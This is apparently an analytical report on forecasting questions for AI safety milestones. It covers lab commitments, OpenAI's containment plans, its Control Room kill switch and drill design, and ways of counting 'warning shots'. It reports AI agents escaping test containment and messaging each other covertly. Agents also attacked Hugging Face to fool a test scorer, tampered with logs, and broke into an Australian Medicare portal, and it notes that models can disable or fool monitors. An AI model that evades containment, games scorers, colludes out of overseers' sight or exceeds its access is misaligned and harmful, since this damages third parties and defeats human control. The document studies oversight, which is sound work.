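| Will Google DeepMind have its models evaluated for dangerous behaviour before 2026? | 20% (October 2025) | Ruling unavailable | 0.04 if No, 0.64 if Yes |
| Will Microsoft have its models evaluated for dangerous behaviour before 2026? | 4% (October 2025) | Ruling unavailable | 0.002 if No, 0.92 if Yes |
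| How many developers will commit to the G7 code before 2025? | Unavailable | One | None |
| Which of three labs will create a board risk committee before 2025? | Unavailable | OpenAI only | None |

A figure of 50% in a saved copy of a Metaculus page may be the starting position of the visitor's own slider rather than the crowd's forecast. One copy of the question on constraining capabilities shows both, with the slider at 50% and the crowd at 17.2%. Copies of the safety-team and evaluation questions show exactly 50% in the first row and no separate crowd figure, so the table omits those numbers.

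The timing of a forecast can matter more than the forecaster's skill. On the question of whether three companies would agree to constrain capabilities, which resolved No, the Metaculus crowd forecast was 10% in June 2025, 4% in mid-September and 0.5% by early November. The 17.2% forecast, which seems to be the oldest, has a Brier score of 0.030, and the November forecast has a score of 0.000025. The November score is more than a thousand times better, mostly because the companies had so little time left to agree.

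Betting against new commitments would have worked well in this period. Metaculus resolved the questions about the summit, the joint statement and pausing models over dangerous capabilities as No. It resolved only the questions about OpenAI's board committee and one developer's support for the G7 code as Yes.

### What the safety-team Yes rested on

The safety-team result is the most alarming in the table and the hardest to interpret. Arb had given three stars to the question of whether at least one leading lab would lack an internal safety team, and Metaculus asked forecasters about this for 2026, 2030 and 2036 in *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team*. The 2026 question is listed as resolving Yes, with no lab named and no reason given for the ruling.

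Under Arb's definition of a leading lab, the question could have resolved Yes because of a fairly obscure company. The definition compares a lab's training runs from the past two years with the largest run ever, and a company that used 1% as much computing power would count. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere explained that a fixed list could miss an upstart or an important Chinese lab, and acknowledged that this definition was fairly inclusive. If Metaculus kept this definition, the Yes could be about a small developer that never had a safety team or a famous one that disbanded its team, and a funder would care much more about the latter.

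A question about "at least one" lab also becomes more likely to resolve Yes as the industry grows. If each lab independently has a 10% chance of lacking a safety team, the chance that at least one lacks a team is 41% with five labs (1 − 0.9⁵) and 88% with twenty. Arb also proposed a question that avoids this problem by asking how many leading labs lack a safety team, but gave it only two stars.

The forecasts for later years suggest that the crowd did not see the Yes resolution for 2026 as the start of a trend. In September 2025, it gave a 37% chance that some leading lab would lack a team in 2030. By June 2026, after the Yes resolution, that had fallen to 28%. Forecasters may have expected the lab without a team to hire one or drop out of the leading group. But the crowd had also grown from 35 people to 41, and six newcomers can move the median of a group that small.

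### Reading conduct from a Yes or No

A count of safety teams would not measure how large a team is or whether it can stop a release. Funders usually want to know whether a lab's measures are "competent", which Sempere lists among the things that are hard to turn into a forecasting question. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and that models could disable or fool them. A question about whether a lab monitors its models would resolve Yes for both the best and the worst of these systems.

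The evaluation question had the same weakness. Metaculus' *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior* (2024) covered seventeen labs, excluding OpenAI and Anthropic, probably because outsiders had already tested their models. Google DeepMind tests its own models for dangerous behavior, so the 20% forecast for it in October 2025 makes sense only if the criteria required something more, most likely an outside evaluator. If so, the forecast was about whether DeepMind would give outsiders access, and it would mislead a reader who took it as the chance that DeepMind tests for danger at all.

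In October 2023, the G7 governments published a code of voluntary principles for developers of advanced AI. RyanBeck (2023), in *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies*, asked how many of the developers with policies published before the UK summit would "express an intent to abide by" the code before 2025. The answer was one. Because the question measured statements, the other developers may have rejected the code or followed it without saying so, and the one that stated its intent may not have changed its practices.

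*Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked about each lab separately and resolved Yes for OpenAI and No for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These answers describe how each company is organised, and a reader can use them to decide which boards to approach. That makes them more useful than the safety-team Yes, although Arb had given board risk committees only one star. They don't rank the three companies by how carefully they handle risk, since a board can oversee risk without a dedicated committee.

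### Questions that could change a choice

Wentworth advised asking about things that would change somebody's plans, and the question on constraining capabilities comes close. If rival labs will not jointly commit to limits, money for voluntary agreements would do more good if spent on legislation or containment. The criteria were fairly clear about who had to sign. In April 2023 the Metaculus definition of a frontier lab covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, and other companies could be added as their training runs grew. The question resolved No, but forecasters already thought a joint statement unlikely, so they learned little from the result.

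Later events also show how narrow the question was. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. This request would not have counted even with a later deadline, because the signatories were individuals and did not commit any company to constraints. The request is probably more informative than the question's No resolution for someone deciding whether to campaign inside companies or in Washington.

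In a companion Metaculus question, *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, fifteen people forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, would arrive with and without the joint commitment. Their median date was May 2030 if the labs made the commitment and April 2028 if they didn't. The 25-month gap may not be the delay that a commitment would cause, because labs might also find it easier to promise restraint if progress had already slowed. As with the conditional question on pauses, Metaculus annulled the half that a campaigner would need, which here was the forecast that assumed the commitment.

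Arb's list contained more useful questions about written commitments. One three-star question was how many leading labs would publish the circumstances in which they would pause training. This looks well chosen after OpenAI's pause in 2026, since OpenAI had committed itself to safeguards more than a year earlier. Another three-star question was what proportion of labs would have an official emergency procedure to follow if they discovered that one of their models was dangerous. That number would help someone choose between writing such procedures and rehearsing them, and the labs' names would help even more.

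Arb gave only one star to the "assist clause" in OpenAI's charter, under which the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI and help it instead. Metaculus ruled that OpenAI had not triggered the clause by 2026, and the crowd gave an 8% chance that it would by 2031. The No resolution is ambiguous, because perhaps no rival ever qualified. Arb had also proposed asking whether OpenAI would make a good-faith attempt to cooperate if most of its non-profit board believed the clause applied. This sharper question would test whether OpenAI keeps its promise when doing so would hurt the company, but outsiders would have to know what the board believed to resolve it.

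Other questions on the list were about the drawbacks and loopholes of government limits on training. One was whether, under a legal cap on computing power, at least one lab would break the rules or find a loophole that made the cap nearly meaningless. A confident Yes would be a reason to spend less on passing a cap and more on enforcing it. Another was how far the United States would fall behind China by 2030 if it imposed a cap in 2025. Arb proposed to measure each country's largest model in orders of magnitude of computing power, then subtract the American lead without the cap from the lead with it. An answer of −1 would mean that the cap had reduced the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, on this measure, by a factor of ten.

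That number bears directly on whether a national pause is worthwhile, and Arb labelled the question suitable for a tournament. But only one of the two leads can ever exist, so a council would have had to make up the other. Arb conceded in a note that the question seemed to make more sense as an estimation exercise than as a forecast.

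## Readiness to contain and shut down AI systems

A lab may have an official emergency procedure and still be unable to carry it out. Arb wanted forecasters to ask about such procedures. In August 2026, OpenAI described how staff would respond if a monitor caught a model crossing a security boundary, but on 20 September it took hours to stop a training run in which a model had gained internet access. Because OpenAI published both the plan and an account of the failure, researchers can check how useful forecasting questions about its readiness would have been before the incident.

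### The plan and the failure

OpenAI's August plan combined containment, which limits what a model can reach, with closer monitoring. The company required stronger barriers around model-written code. It also tightened the controls between its riskier jobs and the internet, so that a single breach should not be enough for a model to get out. Detectors inspected a model's internal activity as it produced each piece of text and passed anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. This monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered.

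For the most serious alerts, the system paged the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected them to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, so they did not need to be sure that anything was wrong before stopping a run. But OpenAI aimed to issue each alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a concern, so a breach could last an hour even if everyone met their targets.

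Much of the plan was unfinished. OpenAI wrote that it had "started implementing" the security requirements, and many jobs involving its Astra model were still on hold until engineers could move them to safer environments. In a letter to two members of Congress, the company said its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* dates the letter to 2 September and describes the eventual goal as monitoring systems that can automatically shut down dangerous activity.

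The September breach came eighteen days later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop that should then have ended the run failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

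The August rule should have settled that confusion, at least if this was one of the most serious alerts. It gave unsure staff 30 minutes to clear the alert before they had to pause the run, but they took about five times as long. One plausible explanation is that they had come to rely on the automatic stop and assumed the run was allowed to continue because it hadn't been stopped. If so, the partly working automatic stop had weakened the human rule meant to back it up.

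Detection had improved a great deal since July. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI began treating the failure of an internal service as a security incident on July 5. It did not discover what its agents had been doing until July 19, according to Digital Trends. Two incidents are too few to measure a trend, but recording September only as "containment failed" would leave out this improvement. It would also leave out what OpenAI most needed to fix, which was everything that happened after a person saw the alert.

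### Four steps from promise to proof

Forecasting questions about a safety measure can ask for very different amounts of evidence. A simple scale has four steps:

1. **Announced:** the company or government says that it will adopt the measure.
2. **Installed:** the measure is running on the systems it should cover.
3. **Drilled:** the measure works in a test that the staff on duty do not expect.
4. **Proven:** the measure works in a real event.

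The table applies the scale to OpenAI's ability to stop a research run, on the first day of September and again three months later.

| Step | Question | 1 September 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | Has OpenAI said that it will pause runs after serious alerts it cannot clear? | Yes | Yes |
| Installed | Can its monitoring stop any frontier research run automatically? | No | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
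| Drilled | Has anyone published a successful unannounced drill? | No known drill | No known drill |
| Proven | Has OpenAI stopped a real breach within 30 minutes under the new rule? | No known case | No known success, one known failure |

The Yes for "announced" was very weak evidence of readiness. After July, members of Congress were asking OpenAI about its safeguards, and it would probably have announced new ones whether or not its engineers could deliver them quickly. A company can also formally adopt a measure without putting it into practice.

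The most useful answer on 1 September was the No for "installed", which would have shown a forecaster that the last stage of the response was missing. But a slightly different question, about whether OpenAI had installed a system for responding to dangerous behaviour, could have resolved Yes, because the company had already described its alerts and paging as part of its "current implementation". Outsiders learned that the automatic stop was unfinished only from the letter, a day later, so a judge ruling on 1 September would have had to guess or ask the company.

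The lack of a published drill is weak evidence about whether a company's shutdown mechanism works, since a company can have a good mechanism and never publish a test of it. The result of a drill would be much more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder thinks a company's mechanism has a 40% chance of working in a real breach. If 95% of companies with a working mechanism would announce that they have one, and so would 80% of companies without a working one, an announcement raises the funder's estimate only to 44%. Suppose also that a working mechanism passes an unannounced drill 90% of the time and a faulty one passes 20% of the time. A pass then raises the estimate from 40% to 75%, and a failure lowers it to about 8%.

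For judging "proven", the September result was more useful than any of the earlier answers, but it came only after the breach. The failure did fairly little harm because the model used its access to ask a chatbot a research question. A drill in early September could have revealed the same confusion without a breach.

### What the 35 seconds measure

On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes how it works. Every job receives an identifier when it starts. The job sends this identifier with each request to the inference engine (the software that runs the model on the chips), and the engine checks with Control Room before answering. Once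 somebody orders a stop, every engine refuses that job's requests.

The stop therefore does not depend on the job's own code, which researchers write in many ways and change often. That code may keep running after the order, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes, but it can get nothing more from the model. If Control Room itself fails, or someone disables it, the engines refuse all requests. This protection already covered frontier models when OpenAI announced the system. OpenAI also continually searches for engines started without the check. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because engines briefly store recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

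These 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order. Diario TI points out that OpenAI gave no figure for the time between noticing a problem and giving that order, which took up most of the time in September. If somebody had ordered a stop on acknowledging the alert, at around minute 18, Control Room would have ended the run before minute 19, but if staff had hesitated for as long as they did, the run would still have lasted more than two and a half hours. A forecasting question about the 35-second limit could have resolved Yes in either case. A better question would measure the time from when the model first crosses the boundary to its last output.

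OpenAI has also tried to make the decision faster. By 18 November, detecting that a model had reached the internet automatically stopped the job and paged the security team, according to 日本時事新聞. Responses to other kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to automate, because the monitoring system first has to judge how serious the misbehaviour is. Frequent false alarms would also stop expensive research and tempt staff to make the system less sensitive. CIOL found no published figures on how often OpenAI had used Control Room or how many stops had followed false alerts, and no independent test of Control Room's speed.

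Control Room covers only research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI publicly said it could already remove models quickly from the separate systems that serve its customers, but OpenAI did not say how quickly.

OpenAI's containment has been tested harder than its stop mechanism. In October the company said that it had used its own agents to look for weaknesses in the few outside connections its training environments still had. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these connections, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, and OpenAI made repairs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet and to contact agents they should be isolated from. The bad results in October make this testing more credible because they show that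 it can find real faults. However, these exercises test only the barriers around a model. To test the people and the stop mechanism, somebody would have to stage a serious alert, preferably in the middle of the night, and time the response.

One successful drill would not be enough to show that a stop mechanism is reliable. A mechanism that fails one time in seven would still pass twenty drills in a row about 5% of the time, since (6/7)²⁰ is about 0.05. To rule out a failure rate that high, a funder needs at least twenty drills without a failure. The drills would also have to vary, because repeating the same easy scenario twenty times gives little evidence about a hard one.

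The drill results would fit well in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which models act as agents. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI admitted that these documents cannot yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. Outsiders would learn more by asking whether a safety case contains drill results than by asking whether one exists.

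### Shutting down compute by government order

Shutting down compute nationwide requires someone with the authority to order it. In July, days after OpenAI disclosed the hack of Hugging Face, two members of the US House of Representatives proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Henrys in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. It would also require developers of especially powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to suspend or shut them down. The bill was still pending in early September.

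The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026 its officials have been able to order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). But the model that got out in September and the one mainly responsible in July were internal research models with no customers, so there was no product to withdraw from sale. The EU's power counts as installed on the four-step scale, but it covers the wrong systems for this kind of emergency.

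Legal authority is also of little use if officials hear about a breach too late, which can happen when they depend on the company to report it. One of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, and the authorities learned of it only in September, according to TechSpot. When members of Congress asked about the July hack, OpenAI refused to give them a log of what had happened.

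National readiness would therefore have several measurable parts:

- the time between a company's detecting a loss of control and its telling the government;
- the time officials need to obtain a lawful order, including at night and on holidays;
- the share of large data centers where someone with the power to act answers the phone;
- the time from the order to the last output, measured in drills;
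- how long hospitals, banks and other essential services can manage without the computers that would go dark.

The last of these affects whether anyone would be willing to order a shutdown. If switching off a data center also makes a hospital's records unavailable, officials will want to be very sure before they act, and the delay could be much longer than the one at OpenAI.

The shutdown switch may also need to be in the hardware. Control Room is software, and it works only while the engines that run the model carry out its commands. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, argued for building kill switches into clusters of AI chips because software safeguards depend on the assumption that "you can pull the plug on the hardware" (TechRadar, *'The models are really devious'*). He also called for equipment to detect abnormal behaviour in the chips. A funder could ask how many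 large clusters contain such switches and how many operators have tried them.

### Shutting down compute across borders

A national shutdown does not stop copies of a model that are running abroad. Scher and colleagues, on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a treaty that is mainly meant to prevent dangerous training but would also help in an emergency. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and check what their owners were using them for. Officials who needed to shut chips down would then already have a list of their locations.

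Location checks are one way to keep such a list accurate. A server at a known place sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, aimed to require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. These checks don't show what a chip is doing or provide a way to switch it off.

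The share of chips that inspectors can locate, the obvious measure of progress, could also be misleading. If the world had ten million advanced chips and inspectors could confirm the position of 95% of them, the other half a million would be enough for five clusters of 100,000 chips each. A question about the number of chips still missing, or the largest cluster they could form, would be more relevant.

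Governments also need to reach each other quickly. The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents in September 2026, according to Axios. Installing a channel falls well short of proving that it works. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from the US defence secretary. As a milestone that takes little effort, the two governments could make unannounced test calls and publish how many each side answered within ten minutes. These calls would show that staff were on duty, but not that a minister would answer during a crisis.

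The upper half of the scale is missing for the most drastic options in Vermeer's study, such as a global internet shutdown, because nobody can rehearse them in full. Forecasters could still ask about parts of them, such as whether governments have named who would make the decision or whether vital services have practised working offline. Good answers would show that a country is better able to survive the measure, but not whether the measure would defeat the AI.

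Forecasts of readiness to contain and shut down AI systems are hard to find. Metaculus has a question on whether three labs would constrain their capabilities, and Arb has one about a public agreement to limit training runs. Both are about whether people will agree to a limit, and neither measures whether anyone could enforce a shutdown within an hour.

### A question that could resolve

The most promising place to start is a single company, because outside evaluators are already going in. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give them "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR is to assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has also agreed, under an accord with the White House, to independent assessments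 of its safety controls. A question could build on this:

**By 31 December 2027, will an independent evaluator report that OpenAI stopped a frontier research run within 30 minutes in an unannounced drill?**

- **Evaluator:** one of the four organisations above, or another that OpenAI does not own or control.
- **Drill:** the evaluator stages a breach of a security boundary, and the staff on duty do not know the date in advance.
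- **Run:** the job is a training run or evaluation with tools, on a model at least as capable as the Astra model that OpenAI was developing in August 2026.
- **Clock:** the time runs from the start of the staged breach to the model's last output for that job.
- **Repeated drills:** if the report covers several drills, OpenAI must have met the limit in all of them.
- **Source:** the judge relies on the evaluator's own public report, and rules No if none appears by the deadline.

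OpenAI's incident reports would be a worse source. The company deserves credit for using one to reveal the failed stop in September. But it described its first set as incomplete, and it has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. If employees disagree about whether to publish a case, an internal advisory group decides. If a forecasting question relied on these reports, OpenAI could look better prepared just because it had published less.

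The drafted question's main weakness is that OpenAI can prevent a Yes by never allowing the drill. A No could mean that the stop failed, that nobody tested it, or that the evaluator could not publish the result. The forecast would be just as ambiguous. A 12% probability of a Yes could reflect a 20% chance that a report on a drill appears and a 60% chance that OpenAI would pass, or an 80% chance of a report and a 15% chance of a pass. In the second case, OpenAI would be far more open but far less able to stop its models. Asking separately whether a report will appear and whether OpenAI will pass if one does would distinguish these cases, but forecasts on the second question, which is more important, could be scored only if a report appeared.

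## Counting warning shots

Outsiders learned only after a model had got out that OpenAI's automatic stop didn't work. People who plan for failed alignment have long expected to learn from such "warning shots", meaning visible, limited AI incidents that show a danger before a catastrophe. Many failure-world strategies depend on a warning shot. For example, a government that won't pay for a shutdown drill today might pay for it after a bad enough scare. The yearly number of warning shots is therefore an obvious milestone to forecast, but forecasters would first have to agree on what to count.

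### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-known candidate is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. As the careers charity 80,000 Hours recounts in *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents, each working on its own, tasks from a test of hacking skill. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages. Some 700 joined the attack, looking for information that would help them fool the test's scorer. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. Hugging Face had to mount an emergency response but suffered no major damage.

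Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. It locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It had missed earlier chances to notice a problem. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

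In November 2025, the sixteen forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) gave a median date of November 2028 and a one-in-four chance that it would happen before April 2027. Judging by the question's title, the Hugging Face attack was such an event, and it happened more than two years before the median date.

After the attack, Metaculus asked whether anyone would confirm before 2027 that the agents had stolen OpenAI model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model elsewhere. Fourteen forecasters put the chance at 7% in *Will it be confirmed before 2027*. The chance that a theft took place could be higher, because someone would also have to find the theft and announce it in time. If the chance of that was one in two, the forecast implies a 14% chance of theft, and if it was one in five, it implies 35%. The investigations don't rule out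 a theft. OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, from METR and Redwood Research, to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Other agents broke into OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July, and 80,000 Hours found no independent account of that intrusion. Because of these gaps, a No at the end of the year will be only weak evidence that no theft took place.

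### Writing a criterion

OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot", but people can disagree about whether it was one. The essayist Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happened that time, so anyone who isn't already worried can call it a minor bug that engineers will soon patch. Loose use of the term adds to the disagreement. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Warning shot* distinguishes the term from a warning sign, which could also be a persuasive book, and from a fire alarm, which creates common knowledge that a technology threatens human survival. It also notes that people sometimes use all three as synonyms.

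Forecasting questions can avoid this disagreement by judging the reaction instead of the event. Manifold's *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* resolves Yes if a single event makes at least two of six named organisations sharply change direction and work much harder on alignment. The price was 18% in December 2025, and the final ruling is hard to find. OpenAI probably qualifies, since it used the phrase "warning shot" and paused some of its training. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September, but Anthropic isn't one of the six. The market also excludes changes caused by several smaller events together, and by September companies were responding to a series of incidents. The required number of organisations is also unclear, because the description gives the threshold as "at least two" in one place and "more than 2" in another.

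This kind of criterion also can't be used to test whether warning shots lead to action, because only events that lead to action meet it.

Other markets use different criteria. A Manifold question on autonomous AI behaviour requires a deployed system, "not just a lab demo". The July attack was mainly carried out by an internal research model taking a test, so a strict judge could exclude it even though it hit real servers. Manifold's *When will an AI-related event dominate the mainstream news cycle* requires a story to lead at two major outlets for three days running. That depends partly on what else is in the news, so an attack in the first week of a war might not qualify.

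It would be easier to judge whether an AI agent entered a computer system without the owner's permission and without any person telling it to. The question writer would still have to decide what to count. The July attack could be counted as one incident, several companies or 700 agents. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 test runs, and reported them together. The writer must also decide how much the circumstances matter. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) points out that, among the hacks disclosed by mid-August, only OpenAI's involved a model getting out of a closed test. In the others, somebody had given the model internet access, sometimes by mistake.

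### Where a judge could look

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, accepts any alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Its editors group news reports of the same event under one incident number, which limits double counting. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. But the database includes deepfake scams and self-driving car crashes as well as incidents involving rogue agents. A funder interested in loss of control would have to sort the entries by hand, because an increase in scams could raise the total even if incidents involving rogue agents became rarer.

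The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that builds its entries from news stories and uses AI to write the summaries. It covers incidents, where an AI system has led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The monitor contains at least three entries for the Hugging Face attack: *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears*, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*. The first dates the attack to 22 July, nine days after Hugging Face locked the agents out. A yearly total taken from the monitor without merging such entries would partly measure how widely the press covered each event.

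Laws could supply a cleaner count. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act shortens this to 72 hours from January 2027. The definition of a reportable incident is narrow, however. California's covers four cases:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
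- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face attack, so it probably had to fit the last case to be reportable. The agents tried to tamper with their activity logs, but their target was the test's automated scorer, and it's debatable whether that counts as deceiving the developer. California keeps individual reports confidential and is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. If a summary gives a yearly total, a forecasting question could resolve on it, but outsiders couldn't check which incidents it included.

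Companies' own disclosures contain the most detail about the smaller cases. In July OpenAI described a model that spent an hour finding a hole in its test environment so that it could post its results on a public website, against its instructions, where earlier models had given up. Researchers can learn a lot from such a case about how persistence changes a model's behaviour, and it would probably never have reached a newspaper if OpenAI hadn't disclosed it. But the disclosures are incomplete, and they often lack the dates a judge needs to assign cases to a year. Outsiders report some of the missing cases. According to TechSpot, the research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this by late September, and the department found no sign that its website or databases had been affected.

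### When reports rise and incidents fall

All four sources record only incidents that somebody both noticed and disclosed. Suppose ten incidents happen in one year and the public learns of 20% of them, which makes two reports. The next year, safety improves and only eight happen, but better monitoring and new laws raise the share to 50%, which makes four reports. Reports have doubled while incidents have fallen by a fifth, so a correct forecast of four reports could easily lead a funder to wrongly conclude that safety had worsened.

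Chance adds to the problem when the numbers are this small. If ten incidents happen every year and each independently has a 20% chance of becoming public, there will be four or more reports in about 12% of years and none in about 11%.

The share of incidents that becomes public has been changing. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies. It reported them on 30 July, nine days after the announcement. The jump in known incidents that summer came partly from companies searching old records, so it is weak evidence about whether models were behaving worse in July than in May.

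A rate is more informative than a total if the tests stay the same. Anthropic's three cases were about 0.002% of the runs it reviewed, and the AI Security Institute's ten were about 8%. These rates aren't directly comparable, since the Institute ran a small set of hacking tests and the two organisations may have counted different things. But if one evaluator gave every new model the same tests and published the share of runs in which the model broke out, the trend would depend much less on anyone's willingness to disclose incidents. This would only work if models couldn't recognise the tests, which is becoming harder to ensure.

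Two separate searches can also give a rough idea of how many incidents remain hidden. Suppose a company's review finds twelve incidents, outside researchers find six, and four are on both lists. The outsiders found a third of the company's incidents. If their six are also a third of all incidents, the total is about eighteen, including four that neither search found. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. The estimate will usually be too low, because both searches tend to find the most conspicuous cases.

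### The Australian breach and late disclosure

Even an incident that does become public may do so after the question has closed. The delays in 2026 were long:

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's model enters three companies' systems | May | By early October |
| OpenAI agents attack RubyGems, a software service | About May | 11 September |
| OpenAI agents make about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki | May and June | 4 September |
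| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government health portal | 19 June | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July |

Willison (2026) reports the Google case and notes that the company confirmed it months later. A judge who counted incidents for the first half of 2026 on 1 July would have missed the first four rows. The Hugging Face attack was the exception, probably because the victim was a technology company closely watching its own servers.

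In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said, "The AI agent found a way around those blocks" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

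Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed the agency that runs Medicare 29 days later. It spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email went to a mailbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard. Prime Minister Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

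A question might ask whether an AI agent will break into a government computer system before 1 July 2026 without any person telling it to. On 1 July there was no public evidence of the Medicare breach, so unless another case had come to light, a judge would have ruled No. A forecaster who had said 5% would have received a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0025. The breach later showed that the answer was Yes and that the correct score was 0.90. Changing the wording to "will be reported" makes No the correct answer, but the question would then be about reports of break-ins, not all break-ins. Metaculus took this approach in *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), which resolved No for the period before 2025.

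A reporting law would have helped with only part of the delay. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so even if the law had covered this breach, OpenAI would have had until about 27 August. New York's deadline would have fallen around 15 August. Neither law would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach in its records and Australia's systems had failed to detect it. Both laws also require developers to report to the state, not to a victim overseas.

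The simplest remedy is to count incidents by the date they happened and wait before ruling. If the judge had waited until the end of 2026 to rule on the first half of the year, all four missed cases could have counted. But forecasters would then wait six months longer to learn whether they were right, which weakens the quick feedback that made milestones attractive.

### Whether more is good or bad news

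Even with a perfect count, a funder couldn't tell from the number alone whether to hope for more warning shots or fewer. More warning shots may mean that AI systems are becoming more dangerous, but they may also mean that companies are getting better at noticing trouble or that governments are more likely to act in time.

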